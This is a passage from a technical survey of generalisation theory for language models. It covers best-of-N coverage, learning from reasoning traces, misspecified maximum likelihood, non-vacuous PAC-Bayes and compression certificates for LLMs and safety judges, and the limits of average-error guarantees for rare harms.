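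With a very large number of weights, covering numbers can grow like a power of $T$. For that case, Chen and colleagues replace length by a variance $\sigma_\star^2$, which adds up how much the features vary with the choice of each next token. Tokens that are nearly certain given the text before them add almost nothing. If features have length at most $B$, the expected coverage value is at most of order

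$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\star^2}{n\ln N}}+\frac{B^2}{n}.$$

In the worst case, $\sigma_\star^2$ is proportional to $T$, and the number of answers needed then does grow with length.

These theorems concern the exact maximiser of the likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage value can be of order $T/(n\ln N)$ for one pass of stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size and one whole answer per step. Some prompts produce gradients proportional to $T$ and require a small step size, which slows learning on the other prompts. Dividing each batch's gradient by roughly its norm removes the explicit factor of $T$.

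### When KL improves and coverage worsens

Chen and colleagues tested the difference on a path-finding task. A small transformer read a list of links in a layered graph and had to write a path from start to finish. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data showed one of them. In 90 per cent of graphs, the choice at each fork followed a rule about odd and even node numbers, and in the other 10 per cent it followed the opposite rule. The prompt determined which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn.

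During training, KL fell steadily, while the coverage value fell at first and then rose as the model assigned less probability to the smaller group's paths. For large $N$, coverage predicted success with $N$ draws better than KL did.

This can happen, for example, when a model cannot tell the groups apart. If it gives each rule probability one half, its KL is 0.693, and it never underestimates the right path's probability by more than a factor of two. If it gives the rules probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, its KL falls to 0.325, but it underestimates the right path's probability by a factor of ten on 10 per cent of graphs. The coverage value at $N=5$ therefore rises from 0 to 0.1.

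A second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers in the graph from 8 to 24. Most graphs were easy, but 6 per cent required either a rule that the model failed to learn or a random choice among many paths. The KL at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not change.

Cross-entropy is therefore an unreliable way to choose among saved versions of a model for best-of-$N$ sampling. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament on held-out answers. It compares each candidate with the rival that most often gives an answer at least $N$ times as much probability as the candidate does, and selects the candidate for which this frequency is lowest. In the path-finding task, the tournament chose versions that succeeded more often than the version with the lowest KL.

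### Learning from reasoning traces or final answers

In many tasks only the last part of the output matters, and the tokens before it are reasoning. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) compares how much training data is needed when the data includes the reasoning and when it omits it. In the paper's model, tokens are 0 or 1, and one fixed next-token rule runs for $T$ steps. The learner must predict the probability that the final token is 1, with an average KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$. It may train on single steps, on full traces, or on prompts paired only with the final token.

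For a finite class of rules, final tokens alone are enough for an expected KL of at most

$$\frac{\ln(|\mathcal F|+1)}{n},$$

and full traces have the same guarantee. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples this is 0.00069, whatever the number of steps. Each rule implies one probability for the final token, so the learner has only $|\mathcal F|$ candidate predictors, and improper prediction can handle outcomes of very small probability.

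For larger classes, the kind of data can matter a great deal. If some number of single-step examples is enough to reach a KL of $\varepsilon/T$ under every distribution of prompts, the same number of full traces is enough to reach $\varepsilon$ on the final token. One random position from each trace can serve as a single-step example, and a rule learned from these examples has an average KL of $\varepsilon/T$ per position. By the chain rule, its KL on whole traces is $\varepsilon$, and discarding all tokens but the last cannot increase the divergence.

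Final tokens can be far less informative than traces. If $m$ traces are enough for a KL of $c\varepsilon$, where $c$ is a certain constant, then a constant times $(T/\varepsilon)(1+m)$ final tokens are enough for $\varepsilon$. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct finite classes that need this many, up to a constant factor. For $T=1{,}000$ steps and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factor $T/\varepsilon$ is 100,000. This is consistent with the finite-class bound because these classes grow with $T/\varepsilon$. Both comparisons also require the change in accuracy. At exactly the same $\varepsilon$, some classes need more traces than single steps, and more final tokens than traces, by arbitrarily large factors.

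These are worst cases, so Doron-Arad and colleagues also study a natural class, in which the next token follows a logistic regression on the last $d$ tokens. With $T=d^2$ steps, learning from traces requires at most on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples, and learning from final tokens requires about $d^2/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 10,000 examples with traces and a million with final tokens, leaving out constants. The bound for traces adapts a result by Dewasurendra based on ρ-estimators and holds for weights of any size.

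The gap in computing time is wider. An algorithm can learn this class from full traces in polynomial time, though it may need more examples than the best statistical bound. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn it from final tokens for all $T\le d$, even to a fixed accuracy, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The assumption is that it is hard to learn parity from noisy labels. In this problem, the learner sees many bit strings, each labelled, sometimes wrongly, by whether the bits in a hidden set of positions have an odd sum, and must predict the label of a new string.

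### When no sequence model in the class is right

The length-independent Hellinger guarantee assumes that the model class contains the true distribution. Without that assumption, maximum likelihood can select a model that is slightly wrong on every prompt over one that is badly wrong on a few, and longer answers make this mistake worse.

Suppose the true tokens are fair coin flips and the class contains two models. Model A is exact except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives heads a probability of 0.965 and loses one nat per token. Model B always gives heads a probability of 0.521. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the values are:

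| | Sequence KL | $H^2$ | $\mathrm{Cov}_{1{,}000}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.198 | 0.000003 |

With enough data, the MLE picks B, whose squared Hellinger error is almost 200 times A's. It also picks B for answers of ten tokens, but B's error is then less than three times A's.

Rohatgi and colleagues determined how large this effect can be. If no model underestimates the true probability of any token by more than a factor $W$, the MLE's squared Hellinger error is at most of order

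$$\frac{T\ln W}{\delta}\,\min_{q}H^2(p,q)$$

plus statistical terms that shrink like $1/n$. A direct conversion from chi-squared divergence would have a factor of $W^T$ instead of $T\ln W$. The dependence on $T\ln W$ remains however much data the learner has, and the $1/\delta$ can disappear only at the price of a slower statistical rate.

The learner can remove the $1/\delta$ by splitting the data into about $2\ln(2/\delta)$ parts, fitting a model to each of half the parts, and using a ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among the fitted models. The pairwise comparisons take little compute because there are only a few candidates. The learner can remove $W$ by mixing a small share of the true distribution into every model during training. This requires the true token probabilities, which are available when a small model is trained to imitate a larger one.

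The factor of $T$ is harder to avoid. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it affects every method that minimises a sum of per-token losses, even with unlimited data. In their construction, however, each position has its own parameters and the best model's squared Hellinger error is about $2^{-T}$, so multiplying it by $T$ does no practical harm. They leave open whether a stronger example exists for such methods in general. For log loss, the example with models A and B shows that the factor can do real harm.

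A ρ-estimator that compares whole answers avoids the factor but is impractical to compute. For models with fixed features and learned weights, Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to something that grows more slowly than every power of $T$ by a certain margin. If there are only two possible tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to about $T/K$ for any fixed $K$, though its running time rises steeply with $K$.

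Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues examined misspecification with coverage as the goal, which can change which model is better. In the table, Model B is worse for someone who wants single answers from the right distribution, but better for someone who can draw 1,000 answers and check them. But maximum likelihood does not always favour the model with better coverage. If Model B predicted 0.53 instead of 0.521, its KL would be 1.8 and the MLE would return Model A, which fails on one prompt in a thousand however many answers one draws.

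For misspecified classes in general, Chen and colleagues show that the MLE's coverage value can be of order $\min_q\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)/\ln N$, even when another model in the class has a value of zero. Their tournament avoids this. With $N=10{,}000$, for example, the share of answers that the chosen model underestimates a millionfold is at most a constant times

$$\min_q\mathrm{Cov}_{100}(q)+0.01+\frac{\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n},$$

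whether or not the class contains the truth.

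## Bounds computed for neural networks and language models

For a trained network with millions of weights, most of the bounds described so far are vacuous, meaning that the error they guarantee is worse than random guessing. The first exceptions appeared in 2017, and since 2023 researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds for language models. They often call a non-vacuous bound for a particular model a certificate. Many certificates apply only to a compressed or altered version of the model.

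### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks still reached zero training error, but they classified only about 10 per cent of new images correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same kind of network also reached zero training error and classified 86 to 89 per cent of new images correctly.

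A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples adds the same amount to the training error whether the labels are true or random. With random labels the generalisation gap is 0.9, so a valid bound must add at least 0.9. It must then add at least 0.9 with the true labels too, which makes it vacuous there.

Bounds based on the size of the learned weights could in principle distinguish the two cases, but their values are enormous. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, evaluated one such bound for two ordinary networks. The bound on the error rate was about 300 million per cent on the MNIST data set of handwritten digits and about $4\times10^{21}$ per cent on CIFAR-10.

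Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter reported in 2019 that several bounds of this type grew with the size of the training set, even as the test error fell. They also extended their argument about linear classifiers, described earlier, to a neural network. The two classes lay on two spheres of slightly different radius in 1,000 dimensions. The trained network classified new points well, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, it misclassified nearly all of them. The moved points are as likely to be drawn as the originals, so uniform convergence again gives no useful bound.

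### The first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy avoided this problem in 2017 by adding noise to the weights. They trained a network with 600 hidden neurons and about 472,000 weights to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the means and variances to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was centred on the random initial weights.

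The resulting posterior had an average training error of 0.028 and a divergence of 5,144 nats from the prior. The bound limited its expected error to 0.161, and its error on test images was 0.034. Training the same network on random labels raised the divergence to about 201,000 nats and made the bound vacuous. Unlike a bound based on class size, the PAC-Bayes bound therefore differs between true and random labels.

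The bound applies to a network that draws new random weights for each prediction, not to the original network, whose test error was lower, at 0.018.

### A language-model certificate, step by step

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models trained to predict the next token. They used the description-length bound for a single hypothesis, so their bounds don't require adding noise to the weights.

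Suppose a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights and a vocabulary of $V=50{,}257$ tokens, is trained on eight million web documents, about as many as OpenWebText contains.

1. Restrict the weights. A random seed generates the starting weights and a fixed random projection. Training changes only a short list of numbers, which the projection turns into small updates of the weight matrices. Lotfi and colleagues call this method SubLoRA.
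2. Count the bits. If the list has 25,000 numbers and each takes 4 bits, the description length $C$ is 100,000 bits. The code must also show where the description ends, so the cost is at most $C\ln2+2\ln C$, or 69,338 nats.
3. Smooth the predictions. Mixing a share $\alpha=0.1$ of the uniform distribution into each prediction confines the loss per token to a range of $\Delta=\log_2(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$, which is 18.8 bits. It raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits.
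4. Apply the bound. Each document counts as one independent example, and its loss is the average over its tokens.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 1.24 bits. Random guessing has a loss of $\log_2V=15.62$ bits per token, so the certificate is non-vacuous if the compressed model's training loss is below 14.4 bits. If the description instead listed all 124 million weights at 16 bits each, the last term would be 174 bits.

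Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters, and the bounds improved as the models grew. They also showed that the training loss in the formula can be estimated from a random subset of the documents, which adds a small term to the bound. Using a subset cut the computation from three days on eight GPUs to 45 minutes on one.

The bound applies only to the restricted model with its predictions smoothed. The following year, several of the same researchers acknowledged in a paper that these compressed models produce ungrammatical text.

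### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) used the number of tokens as $n$, which is about nine billion for OpenWebText. If we store all 124 million weights of the example model at 4 bits each, the last term of the bound is 87 bits when $n$ counts documents and 2.6 bits when it counts tokens.

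Tokens in a text depend on each other, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. But if we subtract from each token's loss its expected value given the preceding text, each difference has mean zero given that text. The running sums of these differences form a martingale, and Azuma's inequality gives the same bound for them as Hoeffding's does for independent examples.

When each token is treated as an example, the method works even for models that nobody trained with a bound in mind. Lotfi and colleagues took published versions of the LLaMA models with weights rounded to between 2 and 4 bits, and computed the loss on Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The largest, LLaMA2-70B, takes 140 billion bits to describe at 2 bits per weight. With $\alpha=0.1$, the formula adds 3.6 bits to its training loss, while random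 guessing among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 14.97 bits. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula adds only 1.2 bits. The larger models had lower training losses, but the smaller ones generally had better bounds.

The quantity on the left of the bound has also changed. It is now

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[-\log_2q(Y_i|y_{<i})\,\big|\,y_{<i}\big],$$

the average loss if someone redrew each next token but kept the preceding text from the data. The bound does not cover new contexts. After a context that permits only one next token, redrawing changes nothing, so the guarantee adds nothing to the training loss there. At the start of a sentence, many continuations are possible and the guarantee says more.

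Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounded quantity is still a good guide to generalisation. They approximated it for GPT-2 models by using LLaMA2-7B to resample the tokens, and found a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 comes in only four sizes, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy across them.

The bound applies to the rounded model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that a bound for the 2-bit version of LLaMA2 need not hold for the original.

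Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation use roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so models and data grow together. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's description then takes up 0.14 nats per token at every scale, and the Azuma bound adds about 5 bits to the training loss however large the model is. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) replaces the range of the loss with its measured variance, using a martingale version of Bernstein's inequality. Larger models have less variable losses, and rounding their weights reduces their accuracy less. The bound on the generalisation gap therefore shrinks with scale, even though the number of parameters per token stays the same.

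### Certificates for fine-tuned models

Models fine-tuned (trained further) on a particular task are easier to certify than models trained from scratch, because the prior can be built around the pretrained model. The description of the learned model then has to cover only what fine-tuning changed.

The smallest adaptation of a language model is a new prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, detect hate speech. Their prior for a prompt is the probability that a language model gives it after a short introduction to the task. "Is this hate speech?" has a negative log probability of 17.4 nats (25 bits) under this prior. With between 150 and 300 examples, the bound on its error rate was 0.468 at 90 per cent confidence, against a test error of 0.112. A longer prompt, optimised for training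 accuracy alone, had a negative log probability of 83 nats and a vacuous bound, and it did no better on the test data. The bound applies to the model as deployed, because only the prompt changed. Madras and colleagues say that the bound is not yet low enough to be useful, and 0.468 is barely below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training changes the model's weights to make successful answers more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed generalisation bounds for versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

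A "student" model learned to imitate a "teacher" that had been trained in the usual way. The student had only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The mathematics student takes 7,726 bits to describe. The bound doesn't depend on how the student was produced, so the teacher's much longer description doesn't loosen it.

Because answers are random, the bound needs two extra terms, one for the 64 answers sampled per problem and one for measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the training problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true accuracy is below the measured accuracy by at most

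$$\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt{64}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2\cdot4{,}096}}.$$

For mathematics, with 456,285 problems and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.109. For database queries, with 2.5 million problems, it is 0.060. The certified accuracies exceeded the original model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from learning the required answer format, which two of the tasks enforce strictly. The certificates apply to the compressed students, which kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy.

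Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified judges, models that decide whether another model's output is safe. They adapted existing safety models to new data sets, and compressed the changes further still. For Llama Guard 3, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, their smallest adaptation takes 80 bits: two for each of 32 layers, and 16 for a common scale. They then used a bound equivalent to the Seeger–Maurer form. For Qwen3Guard, another model with eight billion parameters, the error rates were:

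| Data set | Examples | Ordinary adaptation, test error | Compressed adaptation, test error | Certified limit for the compressed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.360 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.265 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.112 | 0.151 | 0.178 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.169 |

With 300,567 examples, the bound is less than one percentage point above the test error. On every data set, the ordinary adaptation has the lower test error but a bound of 1.000, because its description takes hundreds of thousands to millions of bits. An operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the compressed judge and accept more mistakes. Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score of the judges' probabilities.

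These certificates assume that the pretrained model does not depend on the sample and that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Many of the data sets are public, and developers often do not disclose their pretraining data. If that data included some of the same problems and answers, the prior would depend on the sample and the theorem would not apply.

### Certifying the original model through a substitute

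Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify a network without altering it. They train a second, simpler model $h$, the surrogate, for which a good bound exists. If the target network $f$ makes an error, either the surrogate makes one too or the two disagree, so

$$L(f)\le L(h)+\Pr[f(X)\ne h(X)].$$

Measuring disagreement requires no labels. A modest number of extra inputs that neither model has seen is enough to bound the last term.

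On CIFAR-10 the target network had a test error of 5.8 per cent. With a compressed surrogate, the certified upper bound on the target's error was 35.1 per cent, the sum of the surrogate's own error bound (20.2) and the disagreement between surrogate and target (14.9). When the surrogate makes a mistake that the target doesn't, the mistake adds to both terms, because it is also a disagreement. A PAC-Bayes surrogate gave a bound of 28.1 per cent. On MNIST, where simple models do well, the compressed surrogate gave a bound of 3.5 per cent, against a test error of 0.5 per cent.

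The lowest bounds, 17.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 per cent on MNIST, came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest. Because this held-out test is of the surrogate, the target model can still train on all the labelled data.

The method also answers the objection to certificates for rounded models, because the error rates of a rounded model and its original can differ by no more than the rate at which their predictions disagree. This limit was about 2 per cent for the best 4-bit versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2, two language models used to classify product reviews.

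Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also aim to bound the loss of the original model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Running the model on this rewritten state gives a substitute model, whose complexity is the number of ways to choose which $P$ of the $m$ dictionary features it may use. The bound adds the measured difference in loss between the substitute and the original.

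With 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. For Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, the bound was 13.60, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

These figures are weak evidence that sparse features explain generalisation, because Gemma used 16,001 of the dictionary's 16,384 features. The bound allows 6.5 bits for the choice of features because it estimates the number of possible selections by $(em/P)^P$, which is far too high when $P$ is close to $m$. Counting the 383 omitted features instead lowers the allowance to about 2.2 bits. A substitute that may use every feature needs no allowance, since there is no choice to make.

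The model and the autoencoder were also fixed before the sample was drawn, so the sample is a test set. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to Gemma would give a bound of about 7 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this direct bound is tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation and as a source of warning signals on unfamiliar inputs.

### Comparison with a held-out test set

The simplest certificate sets aside $m$ examples, trains on the rest and counts the errors $k$ on the examples set aside. The number of errors has a binomial distribution, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected error is at most the largest $p$ for which

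$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom mi p^i(1-p)^{m-i}\ge\delta.$$

No valid bound that depends only on the number of errors, and increases with it, can be lower than the test-set bound. With 200 errors in 10,000 test examples and $\delta=0.05$, the test-set bound is 0.0225. The earlier PAC-Bayes example, with the same observed error rate of 2% on 60,000 training examples, gave 0.134. The test-set bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and it applies to the deployed model without compression or added noise.

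A test set would have given tighter bounds than most of the certificates above. For GPT-2 Small, 10,000 fresh documents would give a margin of 0.23 bits per token for the full model with smoothed predictions, compared with 1.24 bits for the heavily compressed model in the worked example. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 training problems. If they had withheld that many problems from training, less than 1 per cent of the data, the margin would have been about 2.4 percentage points instead of 6 to 11. For the hate-speech prompt, a test set of 160 comments with 21 errors would have bounded the error at 0.17 instead of 0.468.

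A training-data bound allows every example to be used for training, which matters when labels are scarce. On the two smallest data sets in the table, Lamb and colleagues found that a test-set bound became tighter than theirs only when about 10 per cent of the data was held out. For Egida that is 79 examples, and 13 errors among them would give a bound of 0.25, compared with 0.36 for theirs. With fewer held-out examples, their bound was tighter by up to 0.27. On Aegis, holding out 1 per cent was enough to make the test-set bound tighter.

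A training-data bound also holds for every hypothesis at once, including any that a developer selects after seeing the results, whereas a test-set bound holds only for a model chosen without the test set. If a developer does use the test set to choose among 1,000 finished models, the union bound corrects for this by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/1{,}000$. In the example with 200 errors, that raises the limit only from 0.0225 to about 0.026.

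The stronger argument for training-data bounds is that they might explain why a model generalises. A test set gives the same bound for any two models that make the same number of errors, however the models were produced. Lamb and colleagues point out that their certificates, in contrast, were tighter for simpler adaptations in 39 of 40 comparisons of whole families of adaptations. But much of this pattern follows from the formula, which includes description length as a term. The test errors in the table show the opposite pattern, with lower error for the longer description.

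### Can one bound be tight for every problem?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2024), Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound computed from the training set and the learned hypothesis can be uniformly tight for models with enough capacity to fit any labels. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true loss for all learning algorithms and all distributions.

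Suppose there are a trillion possible inputs, each labelled yes or no by a coin flip. One learner has the right labels built in and returns them. Another memorises the labels in its sample and fills in the rest by flipping coins. In both cases, an observer sees a random sample and a random-looking set of labels that fits it perfectly. The first learner's error is zero and the second's is about one half. A valid bound computed only from what the observer sees must be at least about one half for the second learner, and it is just as large for the first because the two cases look the same.

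Letting the bound depend on the algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns well on certain collections of distributions, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on all distributions. These results do not apply to a held-out test, because it uses examples the learner did not see.

The theorem allows bounds that are tight on some problems and loose on others. In the example, a PAC-Bayes bound is tight for the first learner if its prior puts most of its weight on the right pattern. The practical question is which prior suits the problems people want to solve.

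Andrew Gordon Wilson, who also worked on the language-model certificates, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a good learner should combine a very flexible class with a soft preference for its simple members. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's power. It can fit almost any data, but it stays close to a straight line if the data do. Such a learner can fit random labels and still generalise on structured data, as neural networks do. The description-length bound reflects the same preference, because its complexity term is small for a simple solution even in a huge class.

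Some of the results above support him. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the same prior gave a useful bound for true labels and a vacuous one for random labels. Lotfi and colleagues found that compressing a language model damaged its recall of memorised facts faster than its recognition of regular patterns, which suggests that the patterns take fewer bits to store.

In most of the certificates, the researchers forced the solution to be simple by restricting or rounding the weights, then used the bound to show that simple solutions generalise. The certificates therefore do not show that ordinary training tends towards simple solutions. The judges' ordinary adaptations generalise better, but their known descriptions are too long to give any guarantee. Much shorter descriptions may exist that nobody has found. The length of the shortest program that reproduces a given model is not computable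 in general, so failing to compress a model does not prove that it is complex.

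## What a small average error does and does not guarantee

The bounds so far limit the average error on new cases from the training distribution. People who rely on a model usually care about something more specific, such as the losses from decisions they base on it or the chance of a rare disaster. A small average error limits the losses from ordinary decisions fairly well, but it gives a much weaker limit on rare events and no limit on the error for inputs that never occur under the training distribution.

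### Acting on learned probabilities

Suppose a doctor picks the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the model's probabilities $q$ were right. Call this action $a_q$, and let $a_p$ be the best action under the true distribution $p$. At any given input, the excess expected loss of $a_q$ over $a_p$ is the sum of three differences:

$$\big(\mathbb E_p\ell(a_q)-\mathbb E_q\ell(a_q)\big)+\big(\mathbb E_q\ell(a_q)-\mathbb E_q\ell(a_p)\big)+\big(\mathbb E_q\ell(a_p)-\mathbb E_p\ell(a_p)\big).$$

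The middle difference is at most zero, because $a_q$ is the best action under $q$. Each of the others compares the mean of a single loss under two distributions. If losses lie between 0 and 1, these means differ by at most the total variation distance. Averaging over inputs and using Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E_X\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E_X\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}.$$

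If losses range from 0 to $B$, the limit is $B$ times as large. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) extends the argument to some unbounded losses. If the losses of both actions are $\sigma$-subgaussian under the model's distribution, the limit becomes $2\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

For the patient with a true return probability of 0.3 and a forecast of 0.4, the KL limit on the excess classification error is 0.208, although the true excess is zero. The limit is nearly exact when the true probability is 0.45 and the forecast is 0.501. The forecast then leads to the wrong decision, and the excess error is 0.1, compared with a limit of 0.102. In general, guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.01 requires an average KL of at most 0.00005.

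When one outcome is clearly more likely than the other, the average KL gives a tighter bound on excess error. If each patient's more likely outcome has probability 0.7, a forecast changes the decision only by crossing one half. Crossing it requires a KL of at least 0.0823 nats for that patient and adds 0.4 to the probability of error, so the excess error is at most 4.9 times the average KL. For an average KL of 0.001, the bound is 0.0049 instead of 0.045.

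### Surrogate losses

Many classifiers output a score $f(X)$ instead of a probability and use its sign as the predicted label, $+1$ or $-1$. Minimising the number of training errors is computationally infeasible for many function classes, so learners minimise a smoother surrogate loss $\varphi(Yf(X))$. A low surrogate loss is useful only if it leads to few classification errors.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, found the exact condition. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if forcing the score to have the wrong sign always raises the lowest achievable expected surrogate loss, at every input where the two labels are not equally likely. Their theorem then gives, for every score function and every distribution,

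$$\psi(\text{excess classification error})\le\text{excess surrogate loss}.$$

For the losses below, $\psi(\theta)$ is how much a wrong sign increases the expected surrogate loss when the two labels have probabilities $(1\pm\theta)/2$. No larger function satisfies the inequality for all distributions.

| Surrogate | $\varphi(m)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Limit on excess error for a surrogate excess of 0.01 |
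|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | $\theta$ | 0.01 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.141 |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | $\frac{1+\theta}2\ln(1+\theta)+\frac{1-\theta}2\ln(1-\theta)$ | 0.141 |

Logistic loss is log loss for a model that turns scores into probabilities. Its $\psi(\theta)$ is at least $\theta^2/2$, which gives the limit $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ again. By contrast, the loss $\max(0,-m)$ is not calibrated, because a score of zero minimises it for every patient, whichever label is right.

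Both excesses are measured against the best predictor of any kind, so the surrogate excess includes approximation error. In the earlier hospital example where the class contains only constant forecasts, the best one has an average KL of 0.1017, so the bound on its excess classification error is 0.45, however much data the learner has. Its true excess is zero, because "no" is a best answer for both groups of patients.

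### Rare events

When one outcome is far worse than the others, the range $B$ of the loss is large and the right decision depends on small probabilities. Let $E$ be a harmful event with true probability $P$ and probability $Q$ under the model. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separately to the outcomes inside and outside $E$ gives

$$1-H^2\le\sqrt{PQ}+\sqrt{(1-P)(1-Q)}.$$

This rearranges to

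$$(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2+(\sqrt{1-P}-\sqrt{1-Q})^2\le2H^2.$$

Dropping the second square gives the inequality stated earlier for maximum likelihood, which in one direction reads

$$\sqrt Q\le\sqrt P+\sqrt2\,H.$$

The event may involve the input as well as the answer, such as a lethal dose for a patient with kidney failure. In that case, $H^2$ is the average over inputs.

Suppose the harm has a true probability of one in a million and $H^2=0.001$. The model may then give it a probability of 0.21 per cent, about 2,000 times too high. For a model that generates text or actions, this probability, $Q$, is the rate at which it causes the harm. For a model that makes forecasts, underestimating the harm is usually more dangerous. Because the inequality is symmetric, a forecast of one in a million is compatible with a true probability of 0.21 per cent. A bound of 0.002 on KL, which implies $H^2 \le 0.001$,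 would lower this limit on the true probability to about 0.04 per cent, but it would barely change the limit on a generating model's rate of harm.

Combining the inequality with the theorem for maximum likelihood shows how much data a guarantee needs. For 1,000 models, including the true one, $\delta=0.05$ and a true probability of one in a million, the figures are:

| Limit on the model's probability of harm | $H^2$ required | Training examples |
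|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00047 | 21,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000041 | 245,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000023 | 4.2 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.000000086 | 115 million |

The class of networks with 124 million weights of 4 bits each is far larger than a class of 1,000 models. The natural logarithm of its size is 344 million. Even if the harm never happened under the true distribution, it would take about 690 trillion examples to guarantee by this argument that the model gives it a probability of at most one in a million.

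Testing for the harm directly requires much less data. If someone can recognise the harm reliably and finds none in three million outputs from the finished model, its rate of harm is at most one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence.

A model with a small average error can also fail completely on a few inputs. If the average $H^2$ is 0.001, Markov's inequality guarantees that at most 1 per cent of inputs have an $H^2$ above 0.1. But the model may be entirely wrong on one input in a thousand, and we cannot tell from the average which inputs those are.

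### An imitator that asks for help

Log loss barely penalises a model for giving probability to actions that a demonstrator never takes. A total probability of 0.002 on such actions may add only 0.002 nats to the loss. The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, would be infinite.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that avoids these actions. It learns while it acts, in a world that never resets, from a demonstrator whom it can ask to take over for a step. The imitator starts with a countable list of demonstrator models and a prior, and updates their weights by Bayes's rule. At each step it does the following:

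1. Keep every model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models at least as likely, including itself.
2. Take each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Use the remaining probability $\theta$, which is positive when the models disagree, to ask the demonstrator to act.

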